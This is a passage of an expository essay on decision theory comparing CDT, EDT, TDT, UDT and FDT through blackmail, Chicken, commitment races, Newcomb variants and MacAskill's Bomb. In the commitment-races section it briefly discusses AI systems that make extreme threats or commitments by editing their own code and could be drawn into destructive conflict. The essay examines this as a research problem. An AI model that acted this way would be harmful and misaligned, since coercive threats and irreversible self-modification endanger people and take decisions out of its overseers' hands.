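It therefore refuses. A TDT agent also refuses if it recalculates what it has seen, as Yudkowsky intended, but pays if it holds the threat fixed. Before the forecast, a CDT or EDT agent would pay up to $89 for a device that made it refuse.

UDT agents give in to some threats. If the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability r, a policy of paying costs $100 × r on average and a policy of refusing costs $1,000 × (1 − r), so refusing is better only when r is above about 0.91. Refusing also helps only if the agent's policy affects the blackmailer's prediction. A blackmailer who can't tell people apart will threaten everyone as long as more than a quarter of them pay. A UDT agent then pays too, unless so many other targets run a related computation that its refusal would make the threats unprofitable.

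In 1984 Parfit distinguished threats, which would hurt both sides if carried out, from warnings, which would hurt only the person warned. A policy of refusing works only against threats. If a newspaper offered $50 for the secret, the blackmailer would profit from publishing it even if no victim ever paid.

Parfit also described two people on an island who can read each other's dispositions. One has a bomb that would kill them both and uses it to enslave the other. The slave can escape by becoming someone who ignores threats. But if the bomber forgets this and makes a threat over a coconut, the slave refuses and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it, which is similar to how causal decision theorists view one-boxing. A UDT agent would count the refusal as rational too. The refusal corresponds to the 1% of cases in the calculation above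 where the blackmailer misjudges a refuser, and refusing is still the better policy when those cases are included.

### Committing to threaten

So far the blackmailer's behavior has depended on the target's policy, but the blackmailer could instead commit to threatening every target regardless of policy. The blackmailer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Target always refuses | Target pays if threatened |
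|---|---|---|
| Threaten only those who would pay | $0, $0 | $90, −$100 |
| Threaten everyone | −$30, −$1,000 | $90, −$100 |

If the target commits first to not paying, the blackmailer makes no threat. If the blackmailer commits first to threatening everyone, the target does better to pay. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and each side wants to commit first.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, for example through someone's earlier malice. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation often restrains them, since a child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying, but sometimes the stakes are too high for it to do so. Each agent therefore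 wants to commit before the others do, and may commit before it has thought enough to commit wisely.

### Two drivers who both commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other by driving straight on. The first driver's payoff is listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
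| First driver dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who sees the other throw their steering wheel out of the window should swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. Whoever throws away their wheel first therefore loses nothing. If both do it at the same moment, they crash and each loses 10.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses a version with the same costs for yielding and crashing as before. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and acts first, and she sees what he does. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare regardless, he swerves and she gets 0. A CDT agent in Alice's place would swerve on seeing him dare, while a UDT agent would dare.

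Suppose there is a probability p that the opponent is "crazy" and dares no matter what Alice's policy is. A policy of always daring is then worth −10p to Alice and a policy of yielding is worth −1, so she should commit to daring only if p is below 0.1.

If both drivers reason like Alice, they can crash. Suppose each must choose a policy without knowing the other's, and each thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the other has already committed to daring. Each also expects an uncommitted opponent to learn of the commitment and give way. Given these beliefs, both correctly calculate that committing is better, so both commit and lose 10. Their beliefs about each other were wrong, and committing early left them no chance to correct them.

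Exact copies avoid this problem, because they can only both dare or both swerve, and a UDT agent prefers both swerving. For two different programs, UDT doesn't determine who should yield. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) compares two UDT agents to people who try to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. An agent can coordinate with its own possible selves this way because they all start from the same prior, but separate agents that ignore what they have learned have no particular reason to share one.

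Each agent would also like to know how the other would react to every policy it might choose. Working that out is harder than choosing a single act, and the agent has less time for it because it wants to commit first. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Playing repeatedly, or imagining repeated play, could help agents learn about each other. But repeated games have many equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone, and agents could still settle on a bad one.

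### Who reasons about whom first

An agent can gain the advantage of being first without acting earlier by the clock, if others work out its commitment before it works out theirs. Kokotajlo describes each agent as learning about the others on its own subjective timeline and yielding to any commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses.

In an example from the discussion under Demski's post, a person plays Chicken against a UDT agent with enough computing power to simulate the person's decision. The person expects the agent to foresee a dare and swerve, so they dare. The better predictor loses, as in the game where a human wrote down 9 and left a UDT agent with 1.

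One commenter wanted the agent to distinguish a madman from a clever opponent who had become a madman to exploit it. If the agent crashed into the second kind, clever opponents would have no reason to become madmen. Another commenter replied that this would require logical updatelessness. After proving that the opponent won't swerve, the agent would have to choose as if it hadn't proved this. The second commenter also pointed out that thinking longer can make an agent too hard to predict, so that it misses a chance to cooperate.

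An agent might try to protect itself by not looking at what the other agent has committed to. If a driver wears a blindfold, the other driver gains nothing by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. But wearing a blindfold is also a commitment to act on one's existing beliefs, and two blindfolded drivers who each expect the other to swerve will still crash.

### When ideas of fairness conflict

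Commitments can clash even when neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

For example, suppose two agents are dividing $100, get nothing if they disagree, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, $100 and $50, so the first agent gets $66.67 and the second $33.33. If each agent insists on the rule that favors it, they demand $116.67 between them. Each also thinks the other is the bully, and if both have committed to severe punishments, they could end up in a war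 neither wanted.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that they would all benefit from learning more first, but each has a reason to commit before the others, so they may commit while they know too little. Another objection is that serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. The reply is that an AI could make an extreme commitment simply by editing its code, might find it easier to make the commitment credible, and might worry less about retaliation or reputation. These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but we can't infer from them how likely it is. Kokotajlo isn't certain that it is a big problem, but is glad to have been unable to carry out an earlier resolution to become updateless.

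### Partial refusals and conditional commitments

One proposed remedy is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose two agents are dividing $100. The second thinks an even split is fair, but the first demands $66.67. If the second accepts with a probability slightly below 75%, the first expects slightly less than $50 and gains nothing by demanding more than half. The second expects slightly less than $25, which is worse than the $33.33 it would get by always accepting. But the disagreement costs them about a quarter of the total on average, whereas they would lose all of it if neither ever backed down.

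This works well against an opponent who adapts to the policy. But an opponent might use the same method to enforce a different idea of fairness, such as by punishing anyone who doesn't accept that the opponent's fair share is two thirds. Each agent is then trying to make the other adapt to its own idea of fairness, and nobody has shown how to derive the right one from a general decision theory.

Agents could also make their commitments conditional on what others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player cooperates. Two FairBots both cooperate, because by Löb's theorem each can prove that the other will. FairBot doesn't cooperate with a program that always defects. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but when players prefer different agreements, they also need a way to choose one. Demski says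 that existing models of how UDT agents could reach agreement cover only special cases or rely on unrealistic assumptions.

In Chicken, a driver could commit to daring unless the other driver has already irrevocably committed to dare. This avoids a crash, but an opponent who knows about the condition has an incentive to commit first and leave the driver with a payoff of −1.

Committing to a procedure instead of a result is more flexible. The agents could promise that when they meet, they will agree on a description of the situation and then apply an accepted bargaining rule to it. Then they don't have to know much about each other when they commit. They still have to agree on which procedures and rules are acceptable, and the $100 example shows that reasonable rules can conflict.

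Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period before commitments become binding. At the end, each side confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others do. Two drivers who had both committed to daring could then back out. An acknowledged drawback is that this would start new races over what people commit to doing at the end of the waiting period. The waiting period also protects only those who adopt it.

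### Staying open to possibilities one hadn't considered

An agent that commits early may not have thought of some important possibilities. Suppose Alice has never considered that her opponent might be crazy. She commits to daring because she is certain that he will swerve, and then sees him dare.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its original plan. An *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have had at the start, given what it has now thought of, and follows whichever of the remaining policies is best according to that prior. If Alice now thinks she should have considered the two types of opponent equally likely, then p is 0.5. Daring is worth −5 and yielding −1, so she swerves. She is only adding a possibility that was missing from her prior, not updating on the fact that he dared.

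A normal opponent can exploit this by daring, because he foresees that Alice will then think of crazy opponents and swerve. She gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to revise its policy when doing so would make it exploitable. That version gets 0 against normal opponents but crashes into crazy ones, so it is much worse by Alice's revised prior. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy by its revised prior, and they prefer that it follow the best policy.

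One objection is that this doesn't end the race, because opponents can choose what to bring to an agent's attention. A defender can reply that opponents can only make the agent aware of possibilities it would have wanted to consider from the start. That seems a good answer to the charge that open-minded agents are irrational, but opponents still have an incentive to exploit them. Macé and colleagues add that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, because other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate.

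*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins its argument with a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor returns a week later and asks for money again because of the same coin toss. A closed-minded agent that paid the first time will pay again, because it still uses its original prior and so the calculation hasn't changed.

A more optimistic post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence), initially argued that agents could resist each other's influence by not simulating each other until they had committed. An update a few days later reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The post now claims only that its solution might stop a conflict from escalating to disaster when two sides make commitments that overlap slightly.

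### Why a CDT agent might not want to change

Commitment races cause trouble when UDT agents meet each other. Dai's case *2TDT–1CDT* is about UDT agents meeting agents who use CDT. Most agents in a population use TDT or UDT, and a few use CDT. Everyone knows the proportions, but nobody can tell which agents use CDT. The agents meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing.

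Suppose 10% of the agents use CDT and the rest use TDT. CDT agents always defect. A TDT agent treats its choice as setting the output of all the other TDT agents, so it expects 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 from cooperating and $1 from defecting. It cooperates, and would do so as long as fewer than two thirds of the agents used CDT.

| | Against TDT (90%) | Against CDT (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | $3 | $0 | $2.70 |
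| CDT agent | $5 | $1 | $4.60 |

CDT agents do much better than TDT agents, and a CDT agent that rewrote itself to use TDT would lose about $1.90 per game. The usual argument that CDT agents would want to become more like TDT or UDT agents therefore fails here. A TDT agent also has no reason to switch, because it expects the other TDT agents to switch with it, which would leave everyone with $1.

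*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists this among the unsolved problems. One of several replies in the post's discussion is that the result comes from the size of the groups. If two groups can each coordinate for their own benefit, the larger one does best to cooperate and the smaller one to defect. Dai objects that the situation isn't symmetrical. If two agents used CDT and one used TDT, all three would defect and the TDT agent would have no advantage. TDT agents also don't care about each other's welfare, and would exploit another TDT agent if they could do so without losing anything themselves.

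Another reply compares the CDT agent to someone who can cheat because everyone else thinks cheating is impossible. Dai answers that the TDT agents know the correct probability of meeting a CDT agent and still do better by cooperating.

A third suggestion is that TDT agents might all defect to discourage people from creating CDT agents. In the example, this would cost each TDT agent $1.70 per game, and it would work only if whatever produces CDT agents responds to incentives, which a random mutation does not.

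The TDT agents also might not cooperate in the first place. One commenter suspected that an agent with slightly different source code might defect even if it used UDT, in which case the CDT agent's advantage would come from being different and not from using CDT. Dai hopes that UDT agents' decisions are related closely enough that they would cooperate despite such differences. If they aren't, the claim that UDT agents cooperate with each other matters little in practice, since real agents would rarely have identical code.

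### Does any theory do best against every opponent?

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, argued in the same discussion that no theory could do best in every game. Any sensible agent playing Chicken would swerve to avoid a rock in the road. But two agents using the same ideal theory would have to treat each other symmetrically, for example by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. So a rock does better against one of these agents than another of them would. Dai doesn't think this resolves 2TDT–1CDT, because a rock doesn't follow a decision theory and so can't want to change it.

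Kosoy also outlined a bargaining process in which each agent begins by aiming for its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands. Once a group can guarantee its members' demands, they fix their strategies and the others continue. In a three-player version of the dilemma, identical agents would all cooperate. If two lowered their demands at the same rate and the third was much slower, the first two might cooperate while the third defected. If all three lowered their demands at very different rates, they might all defect. Kosoy first claimed that the process always avoids outcomes that every player would want to improve on, but withdrew this claim during the discussion.

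How fast an agent lowers its demands depends partly on its prior, and Kosoy thinks no prior is uniquely correct. Dai would find it unsatisfying if the answer to 2TDT–1CDT depended on an arbitrary choice of prior.

### What Dai thought was unsolved in 2023

Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then, and was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track. It had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew that others would stay open for so long. Besides 2TDT–1CDT and commitment races, Dai's list includes the following:

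- People seem to care about themselves in particular, and not just about how the world goes. Someone about to be copied may care equally about both future copies, but afterwards each copy may favor itself. UDT's utility function leaves no room for such values.
- When an agent might be any of several copies, UDT turns the question of what it should believe into a question about its preferences. It is unclear whether this is correct, or where those preferences should come from.
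- UDT agents reason about logical connections using exact descriptions of their own code and inputs. People don't have these, so it is unclear how they should reason about such connections.
- Nobody has settled whether to use logical conditionals or logical counterfactuals, how to define them, or whether they lead to sensible decisions.

Dai also thought that game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents. Dai suggested that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles instead of presenting FDT as a clear advance, but then withdrew this criticism as unfair, having reviewed drafts of the FDT paper without objecting to the presentation.

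Kosoy was more optimistic, and thought that progress on a learning-based theory of agents since these problems first came up had supported the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations, but none of the early attempts to formalize it. Dai replied that philosophical problems often look nearly solved just before new difficulties appear, and still considered most of the listed problems wide open.

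## Judging which theory does better

Much of the case for TDT, UDT and FDT is that their followers end up richer. One-boxers had already used this argument against CDT. People choose in order to get what they want, and in these problems they want only money. If followers of one theory predictably get more money than followers of another, it is hard to see how the second theory could be the better guide to choice.

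Greene defends judging a theory by how reliably it gets agents what they value, given what they believe. Most philosophers instead start from axioms that seem right on reflection, and only later ask how well the people who obey them do. Greene's approach would let us use people's rationality to predict and explain their success, which is difficult if we expect rational agents to do worse than irrational ones.

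### Predictors who reward irrationality

Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that if someone predicts behavior well and richly rewards irrational choices, irrational people will get rich. They thought Newcomb's predictor did this, so the one-boxers' millions were no evidence that one-boxing is rational.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, a short paper of 1981, agreed about Newcomb's problem but asked whether one-boxers have to accept the general point. He imagined a predictor who announces that it will leave the million only if it expects the subject to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Let m₁ be the probability that the million is there given one-boxing, and m₂ the probability given two-boxing. EDT favors one box when m₁ is greater than m₂ + 0.001, so there are three possibilities:

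- If m₁ is greater than m₂ + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational. The predictor rewards two-boxing, so m₁ is near 0 and m₂ is near 1.
- If m₁ is less than m₂ + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational. The predictor rewards one-boxing, so m₁ is near 1 and m₂ is near 0.
- If they are equal, neither choice is irrational. The predictor never leaves the million, so m₁ and m₂ are both 0.

No predictor can convincingly announce a reward for choosing irrationally by EDT's standards, because EDT would then recommend the rewarded choice. EDT agents can miss such a reward only if it comes as a surprise, whereas two-boxers know in advance that they will miss the million. Since one-boxers can consistently reject Gibbard and Harper's general point that a good predictor can reward irrationality, Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

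His proof concerns only what an EDT agent expects when it chooses. But before an XOR blackmail case begins, the same agent can foresee that it will do worse than agents who would refuse to pay.

### Which problems are a fair test?

Yudkowsky accepts that a predictor could reward any way of thinking, however silly. In his *Alphabetical Box* problem, box A contains a million dollars only if the predictor expects the agent to choose by alphabetical order. An agent that takes box A because it calculates that A is worth more finds it empty, while an agent that takes it because A comes first in the alphabet gets the million. Yudkowsky doesn't think this shows a fault in calculating.

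He therefore counts only *decision-determined* problems, in which the payoff depends on nothing about the agent except what it chooses or what sort of choice it makes. The payoff may also depend on chance, as when the box has a 99% probability of being filled for a one-boxer. The Alphabetical Box fails this test because its payoff depends on how the agent reaches its choice, and the chewing-gum problem fails because its payoff depends on a gene.

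Past results can be a poor guide to which choice is better, even when everyone who made the same choice got the same result. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone sick for a week, while vaccine B makes people of one genotype sick for a month and people of another sick for a day. If only people of the first genotype have ever taken B, then judging by the records, everyone should take A. But someone who knows that they have the second genotype should take B.

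Yudkowsky describes an imaginary agent called Gloria who knows the rules of any decision-determined problem, works out what each sort of choice leads to, and makes the best one. By construction, no other agent does better than Gloria on average in these problems. He doesn't claim that this alone makes her rational. CDT agents do as well as Gloria in *action-determined* problems, a narrower class in which only things the agent has already done can affect its payoff.

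A causal decision theorist could say that only the narrower class is fair. On this view, choosing is a way to bring about effects, so paying people for their dispositions seems as arbitrary as paying them to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. If a rescue costs the driver $20 in food and gas, and a trustworthy passenger pays $100, even a completely selfish driver with no opinion about rationality will try to work out who will pay. People can often read each other's intentions a little, so real situations are rarely purely action-determined. This seems a good answer to the charge that such problems are contrived, though it doesn't show that paying the driver is rational.

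### Applying the test

Newcomb's problem is a fair test of decision theories if the predictor is equally accurate about agents who reach the same choice in different ways. Nozick's original version is unfair because his predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin.

It is less clear whether Yudkowsky's definition covers the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The definition allows a problem's rules to refer only to decisions that the agent *definitely* faces at some point. The predictor's rule concerns what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, but an agent that would take both usually finds the second box empty, so it doesn't face that decision. Counterfactual mugging has the same difficulty, because an agent that wins the toss never has to decide whether to pay. Taken strictly, the definition excludes both problems.

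A looser definition of a fair problem includes counterfactual mugging. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) contains much of the report he wrote as a referee of the FDT paper. The version he read counted a problem as fair if the outcome depended only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior" in it and the agent's beliefs were accurate. The choice of definition matters to the comparison between TDT and UDT because the strict one excludes counterfactual mugging, the clearest case in which UDT agents do better.

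Schwarz objects that neither side can define fairness without assuming its own theory. A causal decision theorist will say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents. Schwarz accepts that FDT agents may do best in many fair problems on some reading of "depends", but thinks that reading would be tailored to FDT.

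Gibbard and Harper used the transparent version to challenge the argument from wealth. In their story, a million people play and 10,000 of them find the million dollars. Of these, 9,900 leave the extra $1,000 behind, explaining that people who would take it don't become millionaires. The argument from wealth supports their choice, but Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave money that one can see, so they concluded that the argument must be flawed.

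Yudkowsky replies that a choice can seem absurd only because it conflicts with how one already chooses. He imagines Abby, who picks the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four options. Choosing a 90% chance of $10,000 over an 8% chance of $100 feels absurd to her, but she can still notice that agents without this habit get more of what she wants. The example shows that a feeling of absurdity can mislead, but we can recognize Abby's mistake without first deciding whose winnings to compare.

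### Whose winnings count?

Suppose 2,000 agents each play counterfactual mugging once against a perfect predictor. Of these, 1,000 would pay and 1,000 would refuse. Half of each group loses the coin toss.

| | Agents who would pay | Agents who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average after losing | −$100 | $0 |
| Average after winning | $10,000 | $0 |
| Average over everyone | $4,950 | $0 |

Among agents who have all seen that they lost the toss, those who refuse to pay are richer, but among everyone who played, those who would pay are richer. As with XOR blackmail, we can't use wealth to judge which theory does better until someone justifies one of these comparisons.

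Schwarz would compare how well agents do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. By this measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits he can't prove this is the right measure.

Abram Demski defends the other comparison in comments on MacAskill (2019), *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Demski thinks every decision problem should be stated with a definite procedure for putting agents into it. The procedure supplies the probabilities, and on this view we should judge agents by their average result over all its possible outcomes. In counterfactual mugging, the procedure includes the coin toss, so the average includes the agents who won.

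The claim that UDT agents do best means that they follow the policy with the highest expected utility under their prior. In a one-player game, we can draw the possible events and choices as a tree and calculate the best policy without logical counterfactuals. But different procedures can produce the same situation. An agent that has lost a coin toss may not know what else could have happened to it, so deciding which procedure to assume is about as hard as choosing a prior.

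MacAskill objects that judging choices by a prior is plainly wrong even in ordinary cases. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. By the prior, avocado looks better. Demski answers that the prior ranks *policies*, and the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "always choose avocado". The objection therefore fails against UDT and would succeed only against an agent that completely ignored what it had learned.

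### A visible bomb

In MacAskill's main example, *Bomb*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent learns from a note that the predictor predicted Right. The agent is also the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to what it does.

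The forecast has to concern what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, states this explicitly. Let ε be 10⁻²⁴, the chance of an error, and let L be the loss of money that the agent would consider as bad as burning to death. If the agent takes Left for nothing whenever there is no bomb, the two policies are worth

- Left on seeing a bomb: −ε × L
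- Right on seeing a bomb: −(1 − ε) × $100

The first policy is better unless L is more than about $10²⁶. If L is a trillion dollars, the first policy has an expected cost of a trillionth of a dollar, while the second costs almost exactly $100. UDT and FDT agents therefore take Left.

Given what the agent sees, Left is certain to cost L and Right is certain to cost $100, so CDT and EDT agents take Right. A TDT agent takes Left if it recalculates whether there is a bomb, as Yudkowsky wanted it to recalculate whether it is in the city, and Right if it treats the bomb as given.

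MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that an agent certain of its situation and of what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most utility. Taking Left violates this principle. One could object that nobody should be completely certain of anything they observe, but MacAskill thinks a similar principle would hold for near-certainty.

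Demski compares complaining about the bomb to a gambler complaining about a good bet after the dice have fallen. Someone else in the discussion compares it to mocking plane crash victims for having boarded. Both comparisons leave out the important fact that the agent, unlike the gambler and the passengers, still has a choice and can take Right and live.

A better reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids many things that seem sensible. Under it, a selfish hitchhiker should not pay the driver after the rescue. It also rules out favorable bets between people who can read each other but can't enforce payment. Suppose a predictor offers to pay $2 if a coin lands one way and receive $1 if it lands the other, but pays only agents who would themselves pay after losing. Such agents gain 50 cents per toss on average. Agents who follow Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay when they lose, so the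 predictor never pays them when they win. This will persuade people who are sure the hitchhiker should pay, but Schwarz and MacAskill can accept these conclusions about the act itself.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

Another reply is that if the predictor simulates the agent, and the simulation also sees a bomb, an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking Left causes the predictor to leave out the bomb, which benefits the real agent.

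A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that this depends on what the agent cares about. A person who cares only about this copy of themselves can reason that if they are the simulation, they will end anyway and the choice doesn't matter, but if they are real, Left will kill them. They should therefore take Right. Dai's list of unsolved problems includes UDT's inability to represent such preferences. The commenter thinks this makes Bomb a problem for applying UDT to people, but not for designing an AI, which needn't have such preferences. Someone with these preferences would still want to bind themselves to Left before looking.

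If the simulation sees *no* bomb, it takes Left, so a visible bomb must be the result of an error. What the agent does on seeing the bomb had no influence on the forecast, so UDT agents take Right.

### Do the extreme stakes matter?

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a defense of FDT, holds that Bomb adds nothing to counterfactual mugging except more extreme outcomes. We can check this by replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and setting the error rate to 1%. The problem then has the same payoffs as the earlier blackmail case, with an average cost of $10 for the Left policy and $99 for the Right policy. Many people would still say that an agent who sees a $1,000 fine should pay $100 to avoid it, so the horror of burning to death strengthens the intuition but isn't its source.

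High stakes can also favor taking one box. Yudkowsky imagines a black hole approaching Earth. The open box holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it. A good predictor has put a device with a 99% chance in the closed box only if it expected the chooser to leave the open box. Otherwise the closed box is empty. Yudkowsky asks what the rest of humanity would want the chooser to do. Most people would presumably hope for someone who takes only the closed box, but a causal decision theorist can explain this as a hope that the closed box is full.

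Gauthier's middle position, according to the trilemma post, lets agents abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave them worse off than never having made it. On this view, an agent leaves the $1,000 when both transparent boxes are full, because the disposition to leave it has made the agent rich. It also pays $100 to avoid the bomb. This fits many people's intuitions, but an agent known to choose this way will usually find a bomb and pay $100.

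### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz doesn't think FDT agents always do better, even by the standards of FDT's defenders. In his *Procreation* case, a man knows that having children will make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT tells him to have them. A CDT agent in his position has no children and lives happily.

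One reader objected that if every generation reasons this way, the story requires an infinite line of ancestors. Schwarz answered that the son needs to be only fairly confident about his father. A defender could also say that a family of CDT agents would have died out, so we should count the sons it never had. But if the father would have followed FDT whatever theory his son adopted, the son's disposition doesn't affect whether he exists, and he does better by following CDT. This resembles Dai's case, in which a few CDT agents do well among TDT agents who cooperate. Gloria would have no children either, since she considers only how payoffs vary with *her* choice. So an agent who treats her choice as setting the output of a computation everywhere may not have the most profitable disposition.

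Schwarz also thinks a CDT agent can get many of FDT's advantages by caring about things other than money, as in his answer about Newcomb's Revenge. An engineer could build a CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence or is too proud to give in to blackmail. Evolution may have produced people like this. Such an agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but that situation almost never arises. This is a good answer to the claim that successful agents must follow FDT, but it doesn't show what a selfish agent should do, because changing what an agent wants changes the problem.

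His technical objections concern supposing that FDT returns an output it doesn't return, which is impossible. Mathematicians who suppose something false for the sake of a proof accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. It is also unclear what else should change under the supposition. If FDT's recommendation in one problem were different, its recommendations in other problems might be different too, and an agent could choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

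Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed that they could adapt Joyce's *representation theorem*, a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Schwarz doubts this. Joyce's theorem assumes that if we suppose an agent chooses an act, the agent is certain to perform it under that supposition. In blackmail cases, if we suppose that FDT recommends refusing, the main benefit is that the threat never arrives, in which case the agent doesn't refuse anything.

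### Which processes run the agent's computation?

MacAskill's other objections concern the link between the agent and the predictor. In one example, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, as TDT does when a predictor detects a hidden trait, although the usual intuition in favor of one-boxing didn't depend on how the predictor worked. Several people replied that two-boxing is correct here, because a Scot who takes both boxes still gets the million. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) treats it as an assumption of Newcomb's problem that the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. The reply is consistent, but it rejects the intuition MacAskill appeals to.

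MacAskill also imagines a series of cases in which a simple physical process, like a lesion, gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point FDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing, and it seems implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference. But every theory that picks the best option sometimes switches suddenly. If one hotel's price slowly rises past another's, a traveler's choice changes all at once. With a gating variable, the value of one-boxing rises smoothly as the link gets stronger, and the choice changes when that value passes a threshold. This answers the objection, but FDT still needs a way to measure the strength of the link.

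The most fundamental objection to FDT is that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same computation. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the foreign minus sign means "negative", but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". Nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right. If the same is true of the agent and the predictor, it is indeterminate whether FDT recommends taking one box or two.

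One reply is that the labels don't matter. If a predictor's simulation outputs the French for "one box", the predictor either fills the box in response or doesn't, whatever we take the words to mean. That seems right about labels, but MacAskill also worries that, on most accounts of physical computation, a system runs a great many computations at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure under some elaborate translation. An FDT agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with its choice.

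Demski agrees that a good account of computation must avoid this result, and thinks we need such an account anyway, for example to say which physical systems can suffer. If so, the problem is less specific to FDT, but it is still unsolved. It is another form of the question of who decides which arrows go in the graph.

### A trilemma

The trilemma post tries to show that every theory has to give up something plausible. It uses two assumptions that nobody in this dispute wants to reject, and three principles:

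- *Statewise Dominance.* Suppose the agent can't influence which of several possibilities is true. If it would like B at least as much as A on learning any one of them, and more on learning some, it should prefer B now.
- *Guarantee Principle.* If A forces the agent to have one outcome, and B leaves it able to get a better one for certain, it should prefer B.
- *Causal/Evidential Dominance.* If A is certain to bring one outcome and B is certain to bring a better one, both causally and evidentially, the agent should prefer B.

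The two assumptions are that preferences are transitive and that any outcome between a better and a worse one is as good as some gamble between those two.

EDT violates Statewise Dominance in Newcomb's problem, because an EDT agent takes only the closed box but would take both boxes if it learned the closed box's contents, whatever they were.

The argument against CDT adapts a case from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*. An agent may take an envelope containing $40, box A or box B. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. If it predicted that the agent would take one box, it put all the money in the other. If it predicted that the agent would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Whatever a CDT agent believes about the prediction, the expected values it assigns to the two boxes average $50, so at least one is worth more to it than the $40 envelope. It therefore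 takes a box and usually gets nothing.

The post then adds an earlier choice between two rooms. Room 1 pays $10. In Room 2, the agent plays the game just described, and the predictor makes its forecast after the agent enters. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a CDT agent expects to win at most about $1 in Room 2, so it takes the $10. This violates the Guarantee Principle, because the agent could have entered Room 2 and taken the envelope.

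The post has two slips that don't affect this result. It concludes that at most three of the five principles and assumptions can be true, but the argument shows only that at least one is false. It also gets an inequality backwards, as a reader noticed. With these figures, the agent prefers Room 1 when the predictor is right more than about 90% of the time. The argument requires that the agent has no way to choose a box unpredictably, because an agent with an unpredictable coin could average $50.

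FDT violates Causal/Evidential Dominance in Bomb, and the post argues that this is the best principle to give up. But FDT also violates the Guarantee Principle there, because taking Left burns the agent to death, while taking Right guarantees that it loses only $100. A follower of FDT therefore can't fully claim the Guarantee Principle as an advantage over CDT. A defender could restrict that principle to choices made before the agent learns anything, but could then restrict Causal/Evidential Dominance in the same way.

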